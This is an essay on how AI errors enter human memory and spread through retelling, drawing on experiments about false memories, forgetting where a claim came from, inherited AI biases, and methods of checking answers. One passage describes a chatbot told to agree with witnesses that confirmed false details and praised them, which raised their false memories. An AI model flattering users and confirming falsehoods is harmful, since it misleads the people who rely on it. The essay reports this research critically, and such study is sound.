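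The 100% in the first two experiments overstates how many people were fooled. In experiment 1, 19 of the 72 students wrote down the added word but said there was no chance it had been on the original list. They may have thought their job was to copy the file. In experiment 3, the researchers instead asked about each word in turn, and more than three quarters of the students still said they had heard the added one.

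The last column matters most for the spread of errors, because by then the students had only their own memories. In experiment 2 they claimed to have heard the added word almost as often as words that were on the list (60% and 66%). In experiment 3 the gap was wider (48% and 70%). They rarely claimed to have heard completely new words (2.5% of the time in experiment 2 and 4% in experiment 3).

The students also often accepted words that they had heard on the previous list, at rates of 40% and 35%. After Risko and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, the rate for the added word did not differ reliably from these. The students had seen the added word in their own file a minute or two earlier, and this result suggests that they remembered it rather than imagined it. Many had forgotten that they had only seen the word and never heard it, so the false memory may have been a true one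 attributed to the wrong source.

The students had no reason to suspect tampering, but they were better placed to notice the added word than most people who consult a record. They had typed the list themselves less than a minute before, and the added word was unrelated to the others. Someone who opens a year-old note has much less to compare it with. Risko and colleagues did not test AI, but an assistant with lasting memory could put its user in this position without any tampering. If it misrecorded Ben's renewal date as April, he might read "April" a year later and believe he had said so.

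Chatbots can also distort people's memories of things they have seen. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn et al., 2024), 200 people watched a silent security video of an armed robbery. Most then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained something false. One question asked about a camera near where the robbers "dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. Some participants answered in a written survey and others in conversation with an "AI police chatbot". One version of the chatbot only asked the questions. The other also responded to the answers, and the researchers had instructed it to agree with whatever people said.

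| Share of the five false details that people remembered | Straight afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that agreed with the answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The agreeable chatbot at first more than tripled the rate of false memories, and these memories had not faded after a week. By then, people who had seen no misleading questions were making nearly twice as many errors as before, so the ratio between the two groups had fallen to 1.8. The percentages are averages across the five details. Chan and colleagues also describe the 36.4% as a share of users, but their figures don't show how many people were misled.

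The difference of almost ten percentage points between the two chatbots is a rough estimate of how much agreement adds. When someone accepted the nonexistent car, the chatbot instructed to agree confirmed it, suggested that the camera had probably filmed it and called the person's attention to detail "commendable". An assistant without such instructions might do less harm.

In a follow-up, *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) asked 180 people to read an article. Some then read an AI summary of it and others discussed it with a chatbot. In half of these cases, the AI included false details. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot had the most false memories. They also remembered the fewest points that were actually in the article, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*.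 The misleading summary had a smaller effect. The paper's abstract reports that it increased false memories, while Hedrih reports that the difference could have been due to chance. With only 36 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

The two studies had opposite results on confidence. The witnesses who talked to the agreeable chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who had seen no misleading questions. But those who discussed the article with a misleading chatbot were less confident in their memories than any other group. So Ben can't count on feeling doubtful when his memory is wrong. Pictures can also distort memory. In another experiment, summarised by the MIT Media Lab, people viewed images and later saw either the same images again or AI-generated videos based on altered versions. Those who saw the videos had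 about twice as many false recollections.

The researchers planted all of these errors, so the experiments measure the effects of a false item but not how often people encounter one. Unlike Ben, the participants also had a true memory that could compete with the error, as did those in the research on memory contagion between people.

### Losing the source mark

If Ben remembers that a chatbot told him about the rental cars, he can still decide to check. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested how well people remember what came from an AI. They asked 184 people for 40 short ideas on problems such as plastic waste in the ocean, and then for a sentence explaining each one. Participants took half of the ideas from a chatbot and came up with the rest themselves, then wrote half of the sentences alone and half with the chatbot. About a week later, they saw the sentences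 again and said where each sentence and its idea had come from.

| Who supplied the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Right about the idea's source | Confidence about the idea's source (out of 100) | Right about the sentence's source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Participant | 92.4% | 85.2 | 91.5% |
| AI | Participant | 37.7% | 80.0 | 79.0% |
| Participant | AI | 64.0% | 80.3 | 80.0% |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 78.9 | 89.2% |

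When people had put an AI's idea into their own words, they later identified its source correctly less than half the time. Forgetting alone would bring them down to about 50%, so something must have misled them, most likely the wording. Participants saw only the sentence in the second session, and a sentence in their own style would suggest that the idea was theirs too. Relying on style would also explain why they credited the AI with 36% of their own ideas when the AI had written the sentence.

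Ben did much the same when he turned the chatbot's reply into a one-line email to Ana. If he finds the email next year, it will read like something he knew himself.

Their confidence was little use as a warning. It was only five points lower in the condition where they were usually wrong than in the one where they were almost always right. When they were usually wrong, they were slightly less confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones.

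Zindulka and colleagues also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people remembered the source of 39% of the ideas they recognised and 62% of the sentences. When people guessed, they tended to credit ideas to themselves and sentences to the AI. This makes errors harder to trace, because a false claim is wrong in its content, which people tend to think was theirs.

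Participants switched between their own work and the AI's for over an hour, which made the task harder in one way than most everyday use. Someone who asked a chatbot one memorable question might do better. Participants were also recalling ideas, and the researchers had not made any of them false. People might remember the source of a surprising fact more easily than that of a routine suggestion about recycling.

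Almost everyone knows at the time that they are talking with an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), at least 98% of participants correctly said so after a conversation, whether or not they had seen a label. They remembered the label itself less reliably, and 29.5% of those who had seen no label reported seeing one.

People who only read an AI's text, like Ben's colleague and the readers of her forum post, are in a weaker position than Ben, who had the conversation himself. *Perceptions of AI-generated informational texts and effects of the source* reports an online experiment in which 58.5% of those who read a text labelled as AI-written said it gave no source. Others remembered that there was a source but couldn't name it, so only about 35% of the group correctly identified an AI as the source.

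Keeping the source mark doesn't stop an error from influencing people either. In an experiment in *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, false information affected people's reasoning about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or from an unfamiliar person. An advance warning lowered their trust in AI but did not reduce the false information's influence. The mark is useful to Ben mainly because it shows that nobody has looked at the policy yet.

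### Passed on as the user's own knowledge

Each retelling gives the source mark another chance to disappear. If a share *k* of retellings keeps the mark, and nobody restores it once it has gone, then after *n* retellings:

share of copies that still carry the mark = *k*ⁿ

If half the retellings drop it, *k* is 0.5, and only one copy in eight still carries it after three retellings.

| Retellings | Half keep the mark | 80% keep it | 95% keep it |
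|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 86% |

These rates are invented, but even fairly careful people lose many marks over a long chain. The error also reaches more people with each round of retelling. Suppose each person tells two others and half the retellings drop the mark. In the third round eight people hear the claim, and on average only one hears that it came from a chatbot. The other seven hear an ordinary statement from someone they know.

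The speaker may sincerely believe the knowledge is their own. People who have searched online overestimate what they know themselves, and people who have reworded an AI's idea tend to think it was theirs. If Ben told his colleague that he knew about the rental cars, he would be sincere, and that would make him more convincing.

The evidence that people pass on AI errors in this way comes mainly from incidents. In Lacey's case, false citations passed from AI tools to a filed brief without any record of their origin. They almost ended up in a judicial order, where other lawyers could have cited them in good faith.

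A false reference could take a similar route through published research. The following chain is hypothetical, but each link requires only an ordinary shortcut:

1. A student asks a chatbot for research on rental insurance. It supplies a convincing reference to an article that doesn't exist, with a real researcher's name and a real journal.
2. The student includes it in a thesis without looking for the article.
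3. A lecturer finds the thesis useful and copies the reference into a journal article. The lecturer has never used a chatbot for research and has no reason to think of one now.
4. A citation index that builds its records partly from reference lists creates an entry for the missing article.
5. Another author finds the entry, sees that a published article cites the work, and cites it as well.

A sceptical reader who searches for the title now gets several results, which look like a small body of literature but all go back to one chatbot answer. Anyone in the chain could have stopped the error by trying to open the article, but checking whether other people had cited it would have made them more confident.

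### Errors that outlast the AI

People can also adopt an AI's way of judging and repeat its errors in new cases. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. For some participants, a sample was positive if it had more dark cells than light ones, and otherwise negative. A simulated AI labelled most samples correctly but always mislabelled those with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones.

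| Errors on the samples that the AI got wrong | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

After the AI was removed, people who had used it still made more than three times as many of these errors as people who had always worked alone. In experiment 3 they hardly improved. They also made the error on samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled, so they had apparently learned something closer to a rule than a set of answers. Of five such samples, they classified an average of 3.7 in the direction of the AI's mistake, compared with 2.7 for people who had not yet worked with it.

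Many of them followed the AI even though they knew it made mistakes. In experiment 2, 58% of those who used it said they had noticed errors, as did 81% of all participants in experiment 3.

Vicente and Matute tested people right after they worked with the AI, so the habit might fade within a day. The participants were also not doctors, and knew nothing about the disease beyond the rule. But something similar may happen in hospitals. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a later experiment on the same problem, cites a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing an AI's predictions.

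An inherited habit is harder to trace than a remembered claim. Ben could in principle recall the conversation in which he learned about rental cars, but a clinician who has gradually shifted the point at which a scan looks worrying has no single conversation to recall. The clinician may experience the new threshold as professional judgement, and anyone they train will learn it that way too.

### Coming back as confirmation

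Ana's web search is risky because she treats the forum post as separate from Ben's email. The ordinary rule for updating a belief shows how much difference this makes:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the post if the claim is true ÷ chance of seeing it if the claim is false)

Suppose Ben's email has left Ana 80% sure that the policy covers rental cars, which is odds of 4 to 1. She thinks the post's author is nine times as likely to say so if it is true as if it is false. This raises her odds to 36 to 1, or about 97%. Her update would be sensible if the author had read the policy. But the author was only repeating Ben, and would have written the same thing whether or not it was true. The likelihood ratio should therefore have been 1 instead of 9, and Ana should have stayed at 80%.

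Couples could make this mistake long before AI, as when Ben repeated Ana's own guess back to her, but AI adds new ways to make it. An assistant that searches the web might find the forum post and repeat it in a new answer. One with lasting memory might record what Ben said about his policy and rely on it when he asks again. Either way, he could get his own claim back in more authoritative wording. These routes are plausible, but how often errors gain support through them is still conjecture.

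The closest experimental evidence comes from Glickman and Sharot's *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). They briefly showed 50 people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were more sad, but people answered "sad" slightly more than half the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition program on these answers and had new participants work with it. For comparison, they replaced the program with a group of people who had seen the first group's answers.

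| Share of face sets judged "more sad" (correct answer: 50%) | Chain through an AI | Chain through people |
|---|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% | 53.1% |
| AI or people who learned from them | 65.3% | 54.8% |
| New people, before seeing anyone else's answers | 49.9% | 50.6% |
| New people, while seeing those answers | 56.3% | 51.5% |

The program greatly amplified a small human bias, and the new participants then picked up part of it. The bias did not grow when it passed through people. By their last block of trials, the new participants were calling 61.4% of the sets sad. These were their first answers, given before they saw the program's view of each set, so they were not simply copying it.

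The program exaggerated the bias because its training data were unreliable. If 100 labels are random except that 53 say "sad", a program that can find no other pattern does best by always answering "sad", which matches 53 labels, while random guessing would match about 50. When Glickman and Sharot trained the program on labels like these, it called every set sad. When they used accurate labels with the same slight majority of "sad", its bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

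Labelling answers as an AI's also made them more persuasive. The researchers told some participants that the AI's answers came from a person, and others that people's answers came from an AI.

| Share of disagreements in which participants changed their answer | Told it was an AI | Told it was a person |
|---|---|---|
| Answers really came from an AI | 32.7% | 16.8% |
| Answers really came from people | 31.8% | 11.3% |

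A user who forgets that a claim came from an AI loses a reason to check it, but may also lose a reason to believe it. In this task, at least, people deferred more to an answer when they thought an AI had given it.

Participants also misjudged what had influenced them. In a second task, 120 people estimated what share of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points, while one that guessed about 25 points too high raised their estimates by about 2 points. Relative to where people had started, the two influences were equally strong, but people thought the accurate algorithm had affected them more. An AI's good answers can therefore spread in the same way as its errors, and a user who feels helped by the good answers may not notice the errors.

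The loop with the faces still differs considerably from Ana's search. The people at the end had not supplied the answers that trained the program, and none of them took its output as confirmation of something they had said. The program also learned from a single small set of answers. A commercial language model learns from so much text that one forum post would probably have little effect on it, although a popular misconception might have a larger one.

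*The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) comes closer to the case of one person having their own belief repeated back to them. It models how false beliefs can grow as a person and a chatbot respond to each other, using chat logs from 19 people who had exchanged an average of about 20,500 messages each. Many of the logs came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so they are useful for studying how a belief escalates in severe cases, but not for estimating how many users this happens to.

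### Where the spread stops

Wegner remarked that outsiders can correct a couple whose shared memory has drifted from the facts. Ana and Ben might tell each other for years that they first met in June, until a friend who was there mentions that it was snowing. The friend can correct them because her memory doesn't come from theirs.

Several of the experiments fit this idea. In the chain of people judging faces, everyone could look at the faces for themselves, and the small bias they received from others did not build up. The students with the altered files had their own, weaker memories of the words. In experiment 3, those who rejected the added word while the file was open later "remembered" it 26% of the time, compared with 54% for those who accepted it. Some of this difference may reflect better memories, and the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance. Lacey's case also fits,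 since Wilner stopped the false citations by going to read the opinions.

But having the knowledge isn't always enough. In Vicente and Matute's third experiment, half the participants first worked alone and made errors on only 7% of the critical samples, so they knew the rule and could apply it. When the AI then began giving them wrong labels, their error rate rose to 37%, the same as for people who had started with the AI. People's own knowledge stops an error only if they consult it before accepting the answer, and it is easy to skip that step when an answer is already on the screen.

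At work, colleagues are the outsiders most likely to catch an error, so errors might spread further if people asked AI instead of each other. In *When AI Joins the Team!*, Annunziata, Choudhuri et al. (2026) surveyed 152 software professionals and found no sign that AI was replacing colleagues in this way. Respondents consulted colleagues about specialist matters more often if they were more discerning about which tasks to give AI and where their own expertise was better. Teams that did this more often reported less fragmented knowledge.

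Discerning use accounted for only about 6% or 7% of the variation in how often people consulted one another, and the survey can't show whether one caused the other. People who know their own limits may be both more discerning about AI and quicker to ask a colleague. Everyone in the survey used AI at least about half the time, so Annunziata and colleagues could not compare them with people who worked without it. They also measured how thoughtfully people used AI, not how much, so it remains unclear whether heavy but careless use replaces conversations with colleagues.

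Even a team that talks constantly may have few outsiders if its members all use the same assistant. Suppose three colleagues each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a yes-or-no question. If they learned the subject separately, all three will be wrong one time in a thousand. If they all repeat the answer of an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time, all three will be wrong one time in ten, and Ben will hear the same mistake from three people he has good reason to trust.

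## How errors can be caught and the directory corrected

Ben finally reads the booklet and finds that his policy doesn't cover rental cars. He could now trust the chatbot less, choose more carefully which of its answers to check, or find a better way to check them. At work, he and his colleagues would also have to agree on who does the checking. Someone who knows which of an AI's answers to doubt may still lack the time to check them, and a thorough method of checking doesn't help if nobody thinks to use it.

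### Learning where a source fails

In the experiments with altered files, most students accepted a word the researchers had secretly added to their list. *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation* (Pereira, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people would resist such words better once they knew the file was unreliable. In two experiments, the researchers added a word to the fourth list, told people which word it was and asked whether they had noticed. They then added a word to the fifth list. In the third experiment, they warned half the participants that the file would not be available for the memory test, but showed it to everyone.

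| Experiment | Comparison | Accepted the added word | Accepted a genuine word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (32 people) | Before and after hearing about the tampering | 94%, then 72% | 100%, then 100% |
| 2 (80 people) | Before and after hearing about the tampering | 78%, then 41% | 93%, then 90% |
| 2 (80 people) | Fourth and fifth lists, without hearing about it | 65%, then 58% | 94%, then 88% |
| 3 (160 people) | Expected to have the file, or did not | 66% or 44% | 94% or 91% |

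The two groups in experiment 2 already differed on the fourth list, before anyone had heard about the tampering, probably by chance. Comparing them on the fifth list (41% and 58%) therefore gives a more cautious estimate than the first group's 37-point drop.

People who knew about the tampering became better at telling added words from genuine ones, and they went on accepting genuine words without becoming suspicious of the whole file. A good correction to a directory entry should have this effect. But four in ten still accepted an added word minutes after learning that the researchers had altered their previous list.

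The researchers had also pointed out a specific error in each person's file. The notice beneath a chatbot doesn't identify a specific error, so it may well have less effect. Ben might learn more from a note that the chatbot was wrong about rental cars in March.

The warning in experiment 3 probably worked by making people learn the words properly, though Pereira and colleagues note that the file's unexpected return may itself have made people suspicious. Because this remedy requires people to learn what they had hoped to leave to the file, it makes sense for a few important items, such as the renewal date, but not for the whole policy.

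Teachers can try to correct students' beliefs about AI before a mistake harms them. In *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, Islam, Akgun and Billah propose that students practise with a model that is useful but makes visible mistakes. They tested the idea on 42 students in a data visualisation course, who used a small version of Qwen that runs on a laptop. One group had to think through each task before consulting the AI. Another could consult it at any time but had to check its output against the course materials, and a control group used it freely.

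By the end of the course, students who had to think before using the AI rated its credibility lowest, at 5.65 after adjustment for their initial ratings. Students who had to evaluate its output averaged 6.22, and the control group, which used the AI freely, averaged 6.60. Only the difference between the think-first group and the control group was statistically significant.

All three groups used the same weak model, so the experiment tests the instructions rather than the model. Credibility scores in the control group rose during the course, which suggests using a fallible AI is not enough to make students wary of it. The scores are also self-reported. Lower trust is an improvement only where trust was too high, and Islam and colleagues did not measure whether students caught more mistakes.

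People who use a weak model may also draw wrong conclusions about stronger ones. One student reasoned that if small models hallucinate so much, bigger ones must be even worse. Larger models generally make fewer mistakes, so this student had learned to check but had also formed a wrong belief about the AI systems they were likely to use later.

An AI could instead help correct the entry with every answer by stating how sure it is. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people judged the model's answers better when the wording matched its confidence. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who saw an AI's confidence followed the AI more when it was right and less when it was wrong. But *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that adding a confidence figure to the AI's explanation made no reliable difference when the AI was wrong.

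### Choosing which answers to check

A check is worth making when:

chance of an error × loss if the error gets through × chance that the check finds it > cost of the check

Suppose an answer has a 2% chance of being wrong, an error would cost $50,000, and a check finds 90% of errors. The check is worth 0.02 × $50,000 × 0.9 = $900. If the error would cost only $100, the same check is worth $1.80. If checking takes $10 worth of someone's time, they should check the first answer but not the second. The check would be worth $10 for the $50,000 answer even if only one such answer in 4,500 were wrong.

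By this test, checking the citations would clearly have been worthwhile for Lacey's lawyers. Even if they had put the chance of a false citation at 5%, a 90% effective check would have been worth about $1,400, given the $31,100 that their firms later had to pay, and that doesn't count the harm to their client. But each lawyer was counting on somebody else's check, so the chance of an error seemed close to zero and another check seemed a waste of time.

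The rule also assumes that people check better when they have more to lose. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer over their decisions but tended to defer more often to the AI when it was wrong, though this was a trend rather than a firm result. People can think longer about an answer without comparing it with anything else.

Checking is harder under time pressure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology study, 28 people gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.48 without time pressure and 0.54 with it, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully.

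Designers can instead make answers easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that an AI's explanations can increase overreliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If an assistant shows Ben the relevant clause and its page number, he can check the answer in a minute instead of spending an evening with the booklet. Kim and colleagues, whose results appear in *Is That Clear?* (2026), found that explanations made people rely on an AI more, while sources helped them reject its wrong answers. Sources can also mislead people, as they misled some of the dermatologists who used CORA.

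### Making people answer first

Some designs make users think before they can accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think*. The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In one design, people answered before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. In another they had to click to see the suggestion, and in the third they waited 30 seconds for it.

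| Result | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that make people think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The designs that made people think more than tripled the rate of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people working alone still did much better on those questions. Over all questions, the designs made almost no difference, because people also resisted good advice. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, the averages imply that when it was right, people answered about 72% of questions correctly if its suggestion appeared at once, and about 67% with the designs.

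The three designs did not differ reliably, so the results don't show that committing to an answer is the part that helps. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that such measures often reduce usability and satisfaction. In this experiment the drawbacks were small. People rated the designs as more complex (2.95 out of five, against 2.64), but their trust in the AI and their wish to use the system again were not reliably lower. People who liked a system more also tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so satisfaction is a poor guide for choosing a design.

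A newer trial found no advantage in having doctors answer before seeing the AI's opinion. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 70 American doctors worked on difficult cases with a customised GPT-4, which could compare its diagnosis with theirs and comment on the differences. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion from the start scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% unaided and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between 85% and 82% was not statistically significant, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher.

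Answering first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, but this difference was also not significant. Without six participants who had not followed the procedure, the difference was 92 seconds, or about 15%, and was significant. Nearly everyone enjoyed using the AI in either order (96% and 98%).

Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors, and GPT-4 did well on these cases. Their trial therefore shows the drawback of committing first when the AI is usually right, while the experiment with meals shows how it can help when the AI is wrong. An office that knows roughly how often its AI fails could use both results to decide whether committing first is worth the extra minute.

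In the trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering the doctor's view, but the transcripts suggested that its analysis drew on what the doctor had written. A doctor could then mistake a repetition of their own view for a second opinion. Ben can avoid this by writing his answer on paper and leaving it out of his question.

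Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from studies in which people answer before seeing the AI's answer, the main procedure in 90% of the studies in the survey *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. If answering first makes people more resistant to the AI's answer, these studies may understate how readily people accept wrong answers in everyday use, where few people write down their own answer first.

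### What a second model adds

Someone who decides to check an answer can read through it themselves, ask another model, or, in some fields, have a program verify it step by step.

People who read an answer closely can still miss its errors, as the students who searched circuit boards after the robot seem to have done. Adding analysis or diagrams does not necessarily help. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), adding a language model's analysis to another AI's recommendations did not significantly change people's accuracy or how much they relied on the recommendations. *VArify* (2026) cites work by Li and colleagues in which even experts on knowledge graphs (databases of linked facts) could trust wrong answers too much when helpful-looking diagrams came with them.

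A second model is cheaper than a person and doesn't get tired, but it may make the same mistakes as the first. Models learn from much of the same text and may search the same web pages. If the forum post about rental cars misleads one chatbot, it could mislead another.

Suppose two models are each wrong with probability *p*, and that whenever both are wrong they give the same wrong answer. Let *ρ* be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if one model's errors are unrelated to the other's and 1 if they always fail together. Both are wrong with probability *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). Dividing this by *p* gives the share of the first model's errors that the second model repeats, and the rest are the ones it can expose:

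share of errors exposed = (1 − *p*) × (1 − *ρ*)

The table applies this to the $50,000 answer with a 2% chance of error.

| Correlation between errors | Errors the second model exposes | Value of asking it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | $980 |
| 0.3 | 69% | $686 |
| 0.5 | 49% | $490 |
| 0.8 | 20% | $196 |

Even at a correlation of 0.8, asking a second model takes so little effort that it would be worthwhile here. The danger is that Ben will treat agreement as proof. If he assumes the models' errors are unrelated, he will think both are wrong on only one answer in 2,500, but at a correlation of 0.5 it is about one in 98.

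The correlation depends on the models and the subject, so an office would need to measure it on questions with known answers. If each model gets 20 out of 1,000 questions wrong, unrelated errors would rarely overlap. If the models share ten of those errors, the correlation is about 0.49. Models that give different wrong answers to the same question catch more errors than this formula suggests, because their disagreement still shows that at least one is wrong. Someone then has to find out which answer, if either, is right.

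A checking model may also repeat its tools' errors. *Trusting the Tool* examines whether models that look for security flaws in software rely too much on a scanning program's assurances. In one test, borrowed from research on people, the model must commit to its own view first.

### Proofs that a program can check

Mathematics has a stricter check in Lean, a programming language in which mathematicians can write proofs so that a computer verifies every step. de Moura (2026), in *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI*, stresses that Lean relies on a small trusted core and that other programs can check its proofs independently. Readers then don't need to know who wrote a proof or how careful they were. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents this as an answer to a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result they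 use. It also notes that Lean lets people work with colleagues they have never met.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them the next day (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised 14 others, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend expected more errors to come to light (Retraction Watch, *‘Give this paper a good review’*).

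The withdrawn papers show how errors become correlated in practice. Two of the three depended on a construction that appeared in all of them, so someone who found it in each might have been wrongly reassured.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones had none. This is only weak evidence that Lean catches such errors. All three withdrawals go back to one mistake, and because more than half of the manuscripts had no code, that mistake was likely to be in a paper without code even if Lean made no difference.

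Lean verifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to check that this statement matches the one in the paper. Xena, a blog about Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, so a careless translation is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the translation as a well-formed statement, though it would reject any attempted proof.

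Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader who sees that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that a computer has verified its main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. The corollary is a real achievement and Lean has verified it, but someone still has to check the proof of the conjecture, either by reading it or by writing more Lean code.

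An expert can usually compare the statements quickly, but the definitions behind a recent proof of the classification of finite simple groups take up about 5,600 lines. Someone must also run the code. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory, and the author declined to make any claims about the proof until Anthropic provided a much larger machine.

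Such checks are becoming more accessible to everyone else. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

| Check | What it does well | What it can leave undetected |
|---|---|---|
| A person reads the answer | Notices that an answer misses the point | Plausible details, especially after a long run of good answers |
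| A second model answers the question | Exposes errors that the models don't share | Errors that both models make |
| A program verifies a proof | Finds any faulty step | A correct proof of the wrong statement |

Ben can't translate his insurance policy into Lean, but many everyday checks can likewise be split between a program and a person. For example, a program can confirm that the cases cited in a legal brief exist, while a reader still has to judge whether they support the argument.

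### Naming the person who checks

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules because AI makes it easier to write a paper without understanding it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes the new rules as experiments. The conference expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, up from about 800 in each of the previous two years, and has since listed 1,665.

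STOC authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Under STOC's *Call for Papers*, all authors must be human, must give their names, and are fully responsible for the paper. No one may submit more than five papers. At least one author must also explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes, and a paper without a video counts as withdrawn. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

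In transactive memory terms, the video repairs a directory entry. Reviewers used to be able to assume that a proof's author understood it, and AI has weakened that assumption. The video doesn't establish that the proof is correct, since someone can explain an idea well and still overlook a sign error. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, and watching 1,665 of them at 25 minutes each would take nearly 700 hours. The main benefit may come before anyone watches, because an author who must explain an argument on camera has a good reason to read it first. Similarly, people in Cymek's experiments monitored more carefully when they expected individual feedback.

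Even with the video requirement, a difficult lemma could go unchecked. Only one co-author has to appear, and all of them share responsibility for the whole paper, so five authors could each leave the lemma to the other four, as Lacey's lawyers left the citations to one another. They could avoid this by agreeing who will check each proof and recording it in the paper.

Other conferences have also moved from restricting AI to specifying who is responsible for work done with it. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026) announce in *Preparing for FAccT 2027* that a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing will drop its ban on AI-generated text. Authors must disclose substantive uses of AI, so readers can still tell where it contributed, and they remain fully responsible for the result.

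Authors have always been responsible for their references, yet an audit led by Maxim Topaz found that about one in 277 biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that didn't exist. In 2023, the rate was one in 2,828, according to Retraction Watch. Holding authors responsible works better if someone can see whether they have checked their references.

Explicit assignment might also disrupt an arrangement that already works, since the dating couples in the 1991 experiment remembered less when researchers divided up the subjects for them. That plan changed who should know what, whereas a plan for checking often fills a gap, and strangers in the same experiment lost nothing by having a plan. The risk is greater where someone already checks without being asked. Suppose Carla has always looked over the bakery's tax figures before Dev sends them off, and catches half his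 mistakes. If the four partners appoint Erik as checker, Carla may stop. If Erik then catches only 30% of the mistakes, more will get through than before. Before appointing anyone, the partners can reduce this risk by asking who already checks the figures.

### When the AI is better than its checker

Because reviewers also reject some right answers, review can make a good AI's results worse. With *a* again as the AI's accuracy, *r* as the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils and *d* now as the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects, this happens when:

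*a* × *r* > (1 − *a*) × *d*

In other words, *d* ÷ *r* is less than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). If the AI is right 80% of the time, a reviewer must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one to improve overall accuracy. At 95% the reviewer must be more than 19 times as likely, and at 99% more than 99 times.

In the best condition of the law-school test experiment, people corrected 47.5% of the model's wrong answers and rejected 10.8% of its right ones, which raised accuracy from 60% to about 72%. At the same rates, their changes would reduce accuracy if the model were right more than about 81% of the time. For example, they would lower the accuracy of a model that was right 95% of the time to about 87%. Real reviewers would probably come to trust the better model more, but they would have to cut their mistaken rejections to about 2.5% to avoid lowering its accuracy.

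In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87% according to the results and 90% according to the abstract, while the doctors who used it scored 85% and 82%. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the trial doesn't show whether the doctors made the AI's work better or worse.

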